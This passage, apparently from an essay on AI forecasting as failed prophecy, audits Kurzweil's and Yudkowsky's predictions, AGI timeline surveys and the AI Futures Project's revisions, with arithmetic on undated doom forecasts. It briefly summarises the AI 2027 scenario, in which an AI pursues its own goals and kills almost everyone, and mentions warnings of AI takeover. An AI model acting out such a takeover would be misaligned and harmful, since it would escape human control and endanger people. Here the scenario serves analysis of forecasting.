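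The number of statements differs because the scorers split the text in different places. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves as separate statements gives a score of 50% on a prediction that most people would call wrong.

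Kurzweil also interpreted his own predictions generously. He had written that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and he maintained that they were. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that projected that even by 2015 they would make up only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil defended his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses by arguing that some existed and that he had never said they would be common.

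A score of 42% could still be impressive. Armstrong thinks even 30% is far better than chance, because the predictions are so specific, and he calls Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But nobody has a good baseline. A forecaster can raise his score by including obvious predictions, and dozens of predictions that all depend on faster computers will tend to succeed or fail together. A fair comparison would need other people's 1999 predictions about the same things.

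The ratings for 2019 were clearly worse. All the assessors rejected five statements, including predictions that phone calls would routinely carry three-dimensional images and that a fully convincing virtual sense of touch would be widely available. They rated the statement that a human underclass would still exist as the most accurate. They also correctly rejected the predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. Both came true in 2020 because of the pandemic, which shows that the timing of some predictions had little to do with technology.

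Some readers of the results suggested that Kurzweil is ten years early, which would move the AI he predicts for 2029 to around 2039. Others suggested that everything takes twice as long as he expects, which would move it to around 2059, counting from 1999, when he made the prediction. His record on AI may be better than either rule implies. One commenter on the first audit, who had graded the predictions himself, found that Kurzweil mostly overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation, though many of the software predictions came true only just before 2019. An overall score that includes nanotube chips and virtual touch is therefore a poor guide to his date for AI.

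### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Yudkowsky and Kurzweil attract attention partly because their forecasts were so bold. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a wider sample. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950, 95 of which included a timeline. Armstrong converted each timeline to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

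The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years, but many fell about twenty years after the prediction was made. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The experts' and non-experts' predictions looked almost identical. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is unlikely to embarrass the researcher before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering "weak evidence", which is fair, since about two-thirds of the experts' predictions fell outside it.

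Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they resembled the rest. That resemblance is a reason to distrust the whole set, but it does not show that the remaining dates will also fail. If people always say "about twenty years", the first correct prediction will look just like the failed ones.

The organisation AI Impacts later revised the data in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey averages, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and some entries that did not seem to concern general AI, which left 65 predictions. Those made before and after 2000 still placed AI a similar number of years away, but this is not very surprising because most were made within twenty years of each other. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic, all placing AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole set. That would happen by chance about once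 in 64 times.

AI Impacts also found a difference that the split into experts and non-experts had hidden. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The sample contained only 13 AGI researchers and 16 others, but the difference is plausible, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Public predictions were also often about a decade earlier than similar people's survey answers. People with exciting dates are more likely to publish them, so a collection of published dates will make a community look more confident of an early arrival than it is.

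Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict a marvellous technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Pattie Maes of MIT had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and reportedly found that each predictor's date fell around their seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, who named the law in 2007, reported that nobody had kept her data.

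The Maes-Garreau Law fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of that person's expected death. In the revised data, the correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted number of years until AI was −0.017, practically zero. If the law held, the correlation would be strongly negative, because older people have fewer years left. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law might still hold for mind-copying, which, unlike human-level AI, could directly save people's lives.

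All these tests look at the people who make predictions, but the law might describe their audiences better. Fehlinger calculated that he would be 83 in 2035, which he called "a stretch", and found 2025 "more comfortable". Nobody appears to have tested whether people prefer forecasters whose dates fall within their own lifetimes.

### How believers responded

The AI communities' responses match some of the strategies that religious groups use after a failed prophecy, but not all.

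| Response | Example | Nearest strategy in religious groups | Important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disowning early writings | Yudkowsky | Admitting human error | He disowned everything from 2001 or earlier, not just the dates |
| Changing the mission | The Singularity Institute | Replacing the original goal | Worries about alignment led to the change, not a missed date |
| Generous scoring | Kurzweil | Saying that the event did happen, at least in part | Outsiders could mark the same text again |
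| Avoiding dates | Yudkowsky and the institute | Setting a vaguer date | The vaguer wording appeared before 2005 |
| Auditing old predictions | Armstrong, AI Impacts | None | Members looked for the errors |

Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who happens to have the same name. This is a franker break with the past than most religious leaders make, although William Miller also confessed his error. But a general disclaimer doesn't explain what went wrong. The EA Forum post is not quite right to complain that Yudkowsky had written about his early failure to worry about alignment but not about his missed dates. In a later dialogue he quoted his 1999 forecast and called it plainly wrong, though in the third person, and he objected to using his youthful mistakes as an argument that nobody else could do better.

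The institute's move from building superhuman AI to calling for a halt isn't the goal displacement that Balch saw in Jensen's sect, because persuading every government to stop is not an easier goal. It more closely resembles the shift of peak oil believers to climate change. Yudkowsky first saw nanotechnology as the technology that would destroy the world and AI as the rescue, but he later came to see AI as the threat. His history is consistent with a disposition to expect catastrophe, and also with his having noticed a real danger while preparing for an imaginary one.

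By April 2004, the institute had become vaguer about dates in at least one place. *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) copied a description in which people would create intelligence greater than their own "sometime in the next few years or decades". This is modest evidence of a retreat, since an introductory text may always have been less specific than a research plan. The softer wording was not a response to a missed date, because the range Yudkowsky had given for his AI had not yet begun. He later went further and called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity".

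The audits of AI predictions have no close equivalent in the religious cases. Members of Jensen's sect came nearest when they quietly told newcomers to ignore Chase's dates, but none of them published a table of the predictions. The Singularity Institute, where Sotala worked, paid for the database that he and Armstrong used to argue that timeline predictions deserve little confidence.

Auditing old predictions can also make the people who do it think well of themselves. When a reader returned to the 2009 results years later and suggested grading the 2019 predictions, another wrote that he loved that LessWrong had lasted a decade and could have such comments. Kurzweil was also easier to grade than one of their own. A reader who recommended the 2019 results said that LessWrong had moved on from him and that his predictions "aren't the ones that we'll personally be graded on". The post about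 Yudkowsky was a harder test of the habit and met much more resistance, including a long reply that accused the post's author of extreme cherry-picking.

### Doubling down, and who stayed

By Festinger's theory, the missed dates should have strengthened Yudkowsky's conviction. He did become more certain of AI catastrophe. He remembers putting the chance at around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he thought it was close to 100%. But this was a different belief from the one that had failed, and MIRI attributes its growing pessimism to slow progress on alignment. Yudkowsky has not defended the nanotechnology date or claimed that the institute built its AI in some hidden sense.

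Kurzweil's response was closer to doubling down. Faced with seven apparent misses, he claimed a score of 94%, much as Chase had claimed a perfect record. His critic Anissimov belonged to the singularity community and wanted him to admit some errors, which fits the pattern of leaders defending predictions for longer than their followers do. Kurzweil also had a financial reason to defend his record, since he was a paid speaker and Singularity University charged $15,000 for a nine-day course. For similar reasons, a consultant with no interest in the Singularity might have scored his own predictions just as generously.

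Neither case meets the conditions for testing Festinger's theory. Believers did not wait together for a particular day. Yudkowsky came closest to naming one in his message *The next 100 months* (October 1999), which gave a "hoped-for timeline" in which the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, announced on 6 July 2007 that it was testing an AI. Supporters had also made few irreversible sacrifices. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that he intended to spend his life on the project, but he opposed asking the same of others. He wanted to pay full-time contributors, thought sacrifice was "unnecessary to validate altruism" and disliked plans that required sixteen-hour workdays.

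There are no membership figures to show how the missed dates affected these communities. The institute outlived both 2010 and 2020, but its survival is weak evidence about individual supporters. Nobody seems to have counted the members of the Singularitarian mailing list before and after 2010, or asked people who left whether the dates influenced them. The Extropians' archive would allow a partial test. A researcher could identify people who endorsed early dates between 1999 and 2001 and see how many were still writing about the Singularity after 2010, there or on newer sites such as LessWrong. The comparison group would be people who wrote equally often but never endorsed a date, since many subscribers must have left for reasons unrelated to the forecasts.

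## Forecast dates that moved closer after 2020

Researchers who study failed prophecy expect leaders to choose a later or vaguer date after a predicted event doesn't happen. Between 2020 and 2024, many AI forecasters instead moved their dates earlier by years or decades, before any of those dates had passed. Some moved their dates later in 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Cognitive dissonance can't easily explain these changes, because the forecasters had no failed prediction to explain away. Social causes are still possible, since people can copy a respected colleague's forecast or benefit from an alarming one.

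### What each series measures

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the combined answers: 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 in a survey taken in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, because eight years passed and the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. Twelve of those 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between the two.

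Forecasts in the same surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, researchers estimated that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, 56 years after their date for machines that can do every task, although the two events sound almost identical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that the respondents may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

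In her 2020 forecast, often called "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system to match the human brain, and how fast AI companies' *effective* computing power was growing. Effective computing power is the quantity of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. She forecast the date when it would reach the required amount, with a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

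Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error in the 2020 date to algorithms. Cotra assumed that their efficiency improved by about 30% a year, and it actually tripled each year. Effective computing power therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year, where she had expected roughly 3.6-fold. If the requirement is *n* powers of ten away and supply grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait is

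years = n / log₁₀(g)

Growth by twelve powers of ten takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. This diagnosis came after her 2022 revision, so it explains why her first date was late but not why she changed it.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records in forecasting contests. In spring 2026 it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, under a demanding definition. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts gave AGI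 a 50% chance would be somewhere in the later 2050s.

| Series | Event | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (asked in 2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) |
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines could take over every occupation | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (2024) |
| Cotra | "Transformative" AI, roughly AGI | About 2050 (2020), 2040 (2022) |
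| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (both 2026) |
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined | AGI, on questions with several definitions | 2030 (2025) |

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where anyone can post a forecast. The AI Futures Project cites a combination of their questions, so the 2030 date in the table isn't based on a single definition. Metaculus, for example, has a separate question for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone. Only the AI Impacts surveys and Cotra's forecast show a change over time, and in both the dates moved closer.

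### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's team published in April 2025, describes AI systems that speed up AI research by half in early 2026 and come close to automating coding a year later. China steals the leading company's model, which tightens the race. As the systems improve themselves during 2027, signs appear that the AI is pursuing its own goals, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down. If they keep racing, the AI becomes superintelligent and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. People survive if the committee slows down, though the team thought this ending needed some luck.

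Many readers took the title to mean that AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors meant that 2027 was the most likely single year, or *mode*. The *median*, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, each of the next five years 10%, and all later years together 35%, the mode is 2027 but the median falls in 2031. Lifland's end-of-2025 forecast for automated coding had a similar tail, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

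In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland explains why the scenario is set in 2027. That year was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the two began writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by the time they published, but they kept the date because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. All the team members still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. The best-known AI forecast therefore carried a year that its lead author had already revised.

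The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs how the two men's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI changed from 2018 onward. The group now defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table also includes the group's later updates.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
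| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier than in January | About 18 months earlier than in January |
| November 2026 | The authors give 35–65% for arrival before 2028 | The authors give 35–65% for arrival before 2028 |

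The early entries are rough. Lifland guessed Kokotajlo's 2018 figure from a single statement, that human–machine parity had a 30% chance by 2040. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, which may be a different event. The record since 2024 is much firmer, and both men moved their forecasts later for most of 2025.

### December 2025 and the "delayed" headlines

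At the end of December 2025 the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its April model had. Most of the change came from how the model represented AI's contribution to AI research, and less came from new evidence about AI systems.

One branch of the April model shows how much such choices can matter. It started from the length of task that AI systems could complete, and made each doubling of that length take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

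4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

In this branch, it therefore took AI systems under four years to become able to handle tasks of any length, however poor they were at the start. The group could defend the curve as a short-term approximation, but a forecast that depends on such an assumption can move by years without any new development in a laboratory.

Several newspapers reported the change as a retreat. The Guardian ran a headline saying that a leading AI expert "delays timeline" for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. He complained that the White House had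 taken its ideas about AI from podcasts that had promoted the scenario and wouldn't let him reply.

On 27 January 2026 the authors published a correction, writing that they had never been confident of 2027 and that the articles had compared their old mode with a new median. Some reporters had also mistaken Lifland's settings, the default on the group's website, for Kokotajlo's view. The authors admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or new modes prominently.

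They were right about the comparison, but the headlines were also right that the forecast had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Marcus's claim about the decade was a fair reading of Kokotajlo's median, which by then fell in 2030. His statement that AGI would not arrive in 2027 went well beyond anything Kokotajlo had conceded, and it cannot be confirmed until that year is over.

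### April, August and November 2026

The postponement lasted about three months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep rather than all its human software engineers. The main evidence came from METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. After seeing test data on newer systems, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

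Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder from managing tasks that take a person three years to managing tasks that take one year, because the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings in task length, or a little over six months at his new rate. On this simple calculation, roughly a third of his 18-month revision came from the lower threshold and not from faster progress.

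August brought little change to the dates but a new method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wanted to rely less on METR's task lengths, because nobody knows which length would correspond to full automation. They preferred *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now *u*, full automation needs *U*, and the excess doubles every *d* months, the wait is

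months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 at full automation, and a doubling every 5 months. These estimates put full automation about 21 months away, in spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling about every 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months. Kokotajlo chose the slower rate partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

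METR then estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, less than three months old, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. It also put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast to say that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027.

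They tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's new estimate, the median was February 2027, three months away. Adding an estimate of the speed-up in May pushed the date later again. They acknowledged that the model had been wrong and that they could not firmly establish why.

Press coverage changed too. Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Zvi worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it was only possible. He also thought many revisions were overdue, and asked why people had needed three visitors from METR before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling them.

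### Changed definitions

A forecaster can bring a date forward by redefining the event as something easier to achieve. This cannot explain the earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys, where the forecasts for tasks and for occupations both moved closer. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions that year were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *FAQ* states that the same person has led all four surveys.

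Definitions matter more for the AI Futures Project. Its headline milestone changed from a "superhuman coder" in 2025 to the slightly weaker automated coder, and then to a superhuman AI researcher in November 2026. The researcher is a harder target, so the last change cannot explain an earlier date. In August the group also decided that all its forecasts would assume development at the fastest technically feasible pace, which only some of the authors had assumed before. The new rule moves the date earlier for anyone who expects governments to intervene, even if their views about AI have not changed.

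Some forecasts never define what they predict. In a Korean blog post, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) examines the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. In October 2026 the report ended its predictions with the words "AGI 2027". It had graded its ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong. Lee points out that nobody can grade the AGI prediction the same way, because the report never defines AGI.

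### Commercial interest

Marcus called *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is close. The heads of those companies do give early dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's first results, industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the expert panel expected it later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

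These gaps could come from commercial interest, from inside knowledge, or from a tendency for people who expect AGI soon to take jobs building it. Kokotajlo's median forecast fell from 2029 to 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI, and any of the three could be the reason.

But a gap between insiders and outsiders at one moment doesn't explain a change over time. It is more useful to look at people who have no product to sell. AI Impacts believes its sample underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to, yet its dates still moved closer. (Academics also benefit when their field looks important, so they aren't wholly disinterested.) In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates further away, although investors would have preferred the opposite. Their group now wants the companies to pause, which doesn't fit well with a marketing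 motive, although a story about all-powerful AI may flatter the companies anyway.

Company leaders' forecasts have also done fairly well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Allowing six to eighteen months for whatever a company leader promised in six would have worked well. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation that had warned of early AGI, so he had some reason to like the result, but he counted his own forecasts among those that were too slow. A good record over 18 months on near-term abilities is weak support for a predicted AGI date.

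Commercial interest is hardest to rule out as an influence on the November update. Its main evidence concerned one company, Anthropic, and one of the extrapolations used Anthropic's own graph of how much of its research is done by AI. METR is independent of Anthropic but had to study the company from the inside, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 covers both a modest change and a dramatic one.

### Copying within a network

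The forecasters openly say that they influence each other. Lifland's median fell from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he could later recall only that this was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". In 2021 he had discounted early dates because he thought the AI safety field attracted people who believed in them. By April 2026 he and Kokotajlo were giving some weight to company researchers who kept insisting that automated AI research was near. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one arriving by then, so the fact that some do expect it must be at least slight evidence for it.

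Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates also converged, from medians 31 years apart in 2021 to four years apart by January 2026. This can't show whether they copied each other or responded to the same evidence, because two people who work together and read the same test results would converge either way. But influence moved dates later as well as earlier, which would not happen in a network that only amplified alarm. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him, though he suspected that a recent slowdown in one method of improving AI had made him receptive to it.

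People outside the network also changed their forecasts, though by less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 of its experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9. Because the same people answered both times, changes in who responded can't explain the shift, whereas they could in the AI Impacts surveys.

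| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters, who have the least connection to AI companies or safety groups among the specialists, moved nearly twice as far as the experts. Participants moved in both directions, with 15% raising their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowering it by as much. That looks like people weighing mixed news rather than a mass conversion.

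Researchers could better test for copying by privately asking forecasters for their dates just before and just after a major report, then comparing those who had seen their colleagues' reactions with those who had not. The METR report would have suited this test because, within days, the safety researcher Paul Christiano was warning of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and many others had publicly revised their dates.

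### Response to evidence

The direct argument for this explanation is that AI systems kept beating specific expectations. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That gave anyone who had not expected such a result until December good reason to revise their expectations.

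Evidence also explains why forecasts moved in both directions better than the other explanations do. Lifland moved his date closer in 2022, after he and most other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In July 2025 he moved it further away, partly because he had corrected errors in his model. In 2026 both he and Kokotajlo moved their dates closer after new measurements. The December 2025 revision fits this explanation less well because it came mostly from rethinking the model, although correcting a mistake is also a reason to change a forecast. Whether a rational forecaster would make revisions this large is a separate question.

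The evidence was mostly about coding, though. Using it to forecast a date for AGI requires assumptions about thresholds and feedback, and Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one shows that a strong impression can change an assumption as well as a measurement can. The need for such assumptions may be why the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, after watching the same progress, still gave a median of 2050. Evidence best explains the direction in which most people moved, but how far each person moved depended more on assumptions, which probably did spread through the network.

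### Aum Shinrikyo

Religious groups have occasionally brought their dates forward too. The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted a final world war around the end of the century and taught that enough spiritually advanced followers could avert it. In the early 1990s he moved the date to 1997 or, by some accounts, even earlier, and he became more certain that nobody could prevent the war.

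Scholars usually link this change to Aum's own troubles. All of its candidates lost in the 1990 general election, and it was in conflict with neighbours and the families of its members. It also had crimes to hide, including the 1989 murder of a lawyer who had campaigned against it. Asahara presented this opposition as a sign that the war was near, while the group built weapons for it. The group changed its dates as its fortunes changed, not in response to any measurement an outsider could repeat.

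AI companies share one feature with Aum, in that they are building the thing whose arrival they forecast, so their dates are partly plans. The forecasters follow a different pattern. If hostility drove their dates, the dates should have moved closer as criticism grew. But Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later during most of 2025, while critics were attacking their scenario, which the US Vice President had mentioned. They moved their dates closer in April 2026, after the mockery over the "delay", but the timing also matches METR's new data, and the group published the numbers behind the change.

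## Forecasts without a fixed date, and whether they can be shown wrong

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish forecasts with dates that others can check, but many warnings about AI have no date. Some give a probability of catastrophe without a time period, and others predict what will happen if somebody builds a certain kind of machine. Critics argue that such warnings can never be shown wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. They call its theory "functionally unfalsifiable" and its method closer to theology than to science. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute.

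Whether a warning without a date can be shown wrong depends on its form. Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as anything that constrains what people expect of the future. By that definition, a claim of the form "if A, then B" is a prediction just as a dated forecast is.

| Form of claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated probability | Hubinger: more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | The decade passes and people are alive, though this counts only slightly |
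| P(doom) with no date | "My P(doom) is 10%" | Nothing that happens in any particular year |
| Conditional warning | Yudkowsky and Soares: everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Somebody builds it and people survive |

### How much a quiet period counts against a forecast

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 40% chance of happening by a certain date and a rival gives it 5%. An observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The date passes and nothing happens, an outcome to which the bolder forecaster had given 60% and the rival 95%. The observer's confidence in the bolder forecaster should now be

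0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39%

If the bolder forecaster had given the event 99%, confidence in that forecaster after a miss would be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.95), or about 1%. Prophets who name a day, as Martin and Jensen did, are usually about this certain, so one missed date destroys nearly all their credibility. Confidence in the 40% forecaster falls only from 50% to 39%. A second and third miss would lower it further, but the first lowers it too little for "failed prophecy" to be the right name for a single missed date of this kind.

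Forecasts that give an event a low probability lose even less credibility when it doesn't happen. Suppose a rival gives extinction a 1% chance over the same decade for which Hubinger gives it 10%. If everyone is still alive at the end, an observer who began with even odds between the two should put the probability that Hubinger's forecast was the better one at about 48%. The drop is small because Hubinger also said that extinction was unlikely. Shlegeris's "maybe 20%" covers only one year, so it can be tested more often. Against a rival at 1%, one year without the event would lower the probability that his forecast was the better one from 50% to about 45%. If both repeated their forecasts every year for ten years and nothing happened, it would fall to about 11%.

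These calculations need a probability from both sides. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance at around 6%. If the date passes without powerful AI, an observer who started at even odds should lower their confidence in Anthropic to 35% if the company meant a 50% chance, or to 10% if it meant 90%. The post's author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions.

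A P(doom) without a date can't be tested like this at all. Let *q* be the probability of doom at any time and *F* the share of that probability that the forecaster expected to fall before today. The chance of a quiet period up to now was then

1 − qF

Someone with a P(doom) of 50% who expected half of the danger to have passed by now gave a 75% chance of no catastrophe so far. The absence of one is therefore evidence in favor of a rival who gave it 99%. If *F*, the share of the danger expected to have passed by now, is zero, the absence of a catastrophe was certain and doesn't count against the forecast. People who state only a P(doom) don't give *F*, so others can't tell which case applies. Yudkowsky's April 2022 post announcing a strategy of "death with dignity" has the same problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) quotes the post, which was ostensibly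 an April Fool's joke, as calling it "obvious" that humanity would not solve the alignment problem. The quoted passage gives no year.

Adding a year to an undated forecast makes it much easier to show wrong, provided that the forecaster also says what will happen in that year. Zvi lists several events that people mean by a "timeline", including a new capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death. These could be years apart.

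### A date that is always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictors most often placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. This looks like bias, and it may be. But a perfectly consistent forecaster can do the same. Suppose the chance of the event is a constant 3.5% a year, applied continuously. The probability that it hasn't happened after *t* years is e^(−0.035t), and the median wait is

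ln 2 / 0.035 ≈ 20 years

A forecaster may believe that an event has the same chance of happening each year until it happens. If that forecaster's median date is 2046 in 2026, and nothing has happened by 2036, the median date becomes 2056. The forecaster is not being evasive, because the later date follows from the same belief, just as a physicist gives a surviving radioactive atom the same half-life as before.

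The defence has two problems. First, if the constant rate had applied since 1950, the chance of reaching 2026 without human-level AI would have been about 7%, so a reasonable person would by now suspect that the true rate had been lower. Second, a constant rate implies that the past ten years of research brought human-level AI no closer, which hardly anyone in these communities believes. Someone who thinks progress accumulates should expect the remaining wait to shrink. If it stays at twenty years, either the belief in progress or the original estimate was wrong.

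### Checking a run of revisions

A forecaster who expects to say 60% next year has no reason to say 40% today. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 40% might, for example, see a one-in-four chance of rising to 70% and a three-in-four chance of falling to 30%, because

0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40

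The revisions can be large, but nobody should be able to predict their direction beforehand.

The rule applies to fixed questions, such as whether a superhuman AI researcher will exist before 2030, but not to median dates, which move later with each year that passes without the event, even for a perfect forecaster. In the constant-rate example, the chance of the event by 2046 is 50% in 2026 but only about 30% in 2036 if nothing has happened. This fall is balanced by the roughly 30% chance that the event happens before 2036, which would raise the probability to 100%. Gradual movement towards later dates is therefore normal while people are waiting, but steady movement towards earlier dates is more suspicious.

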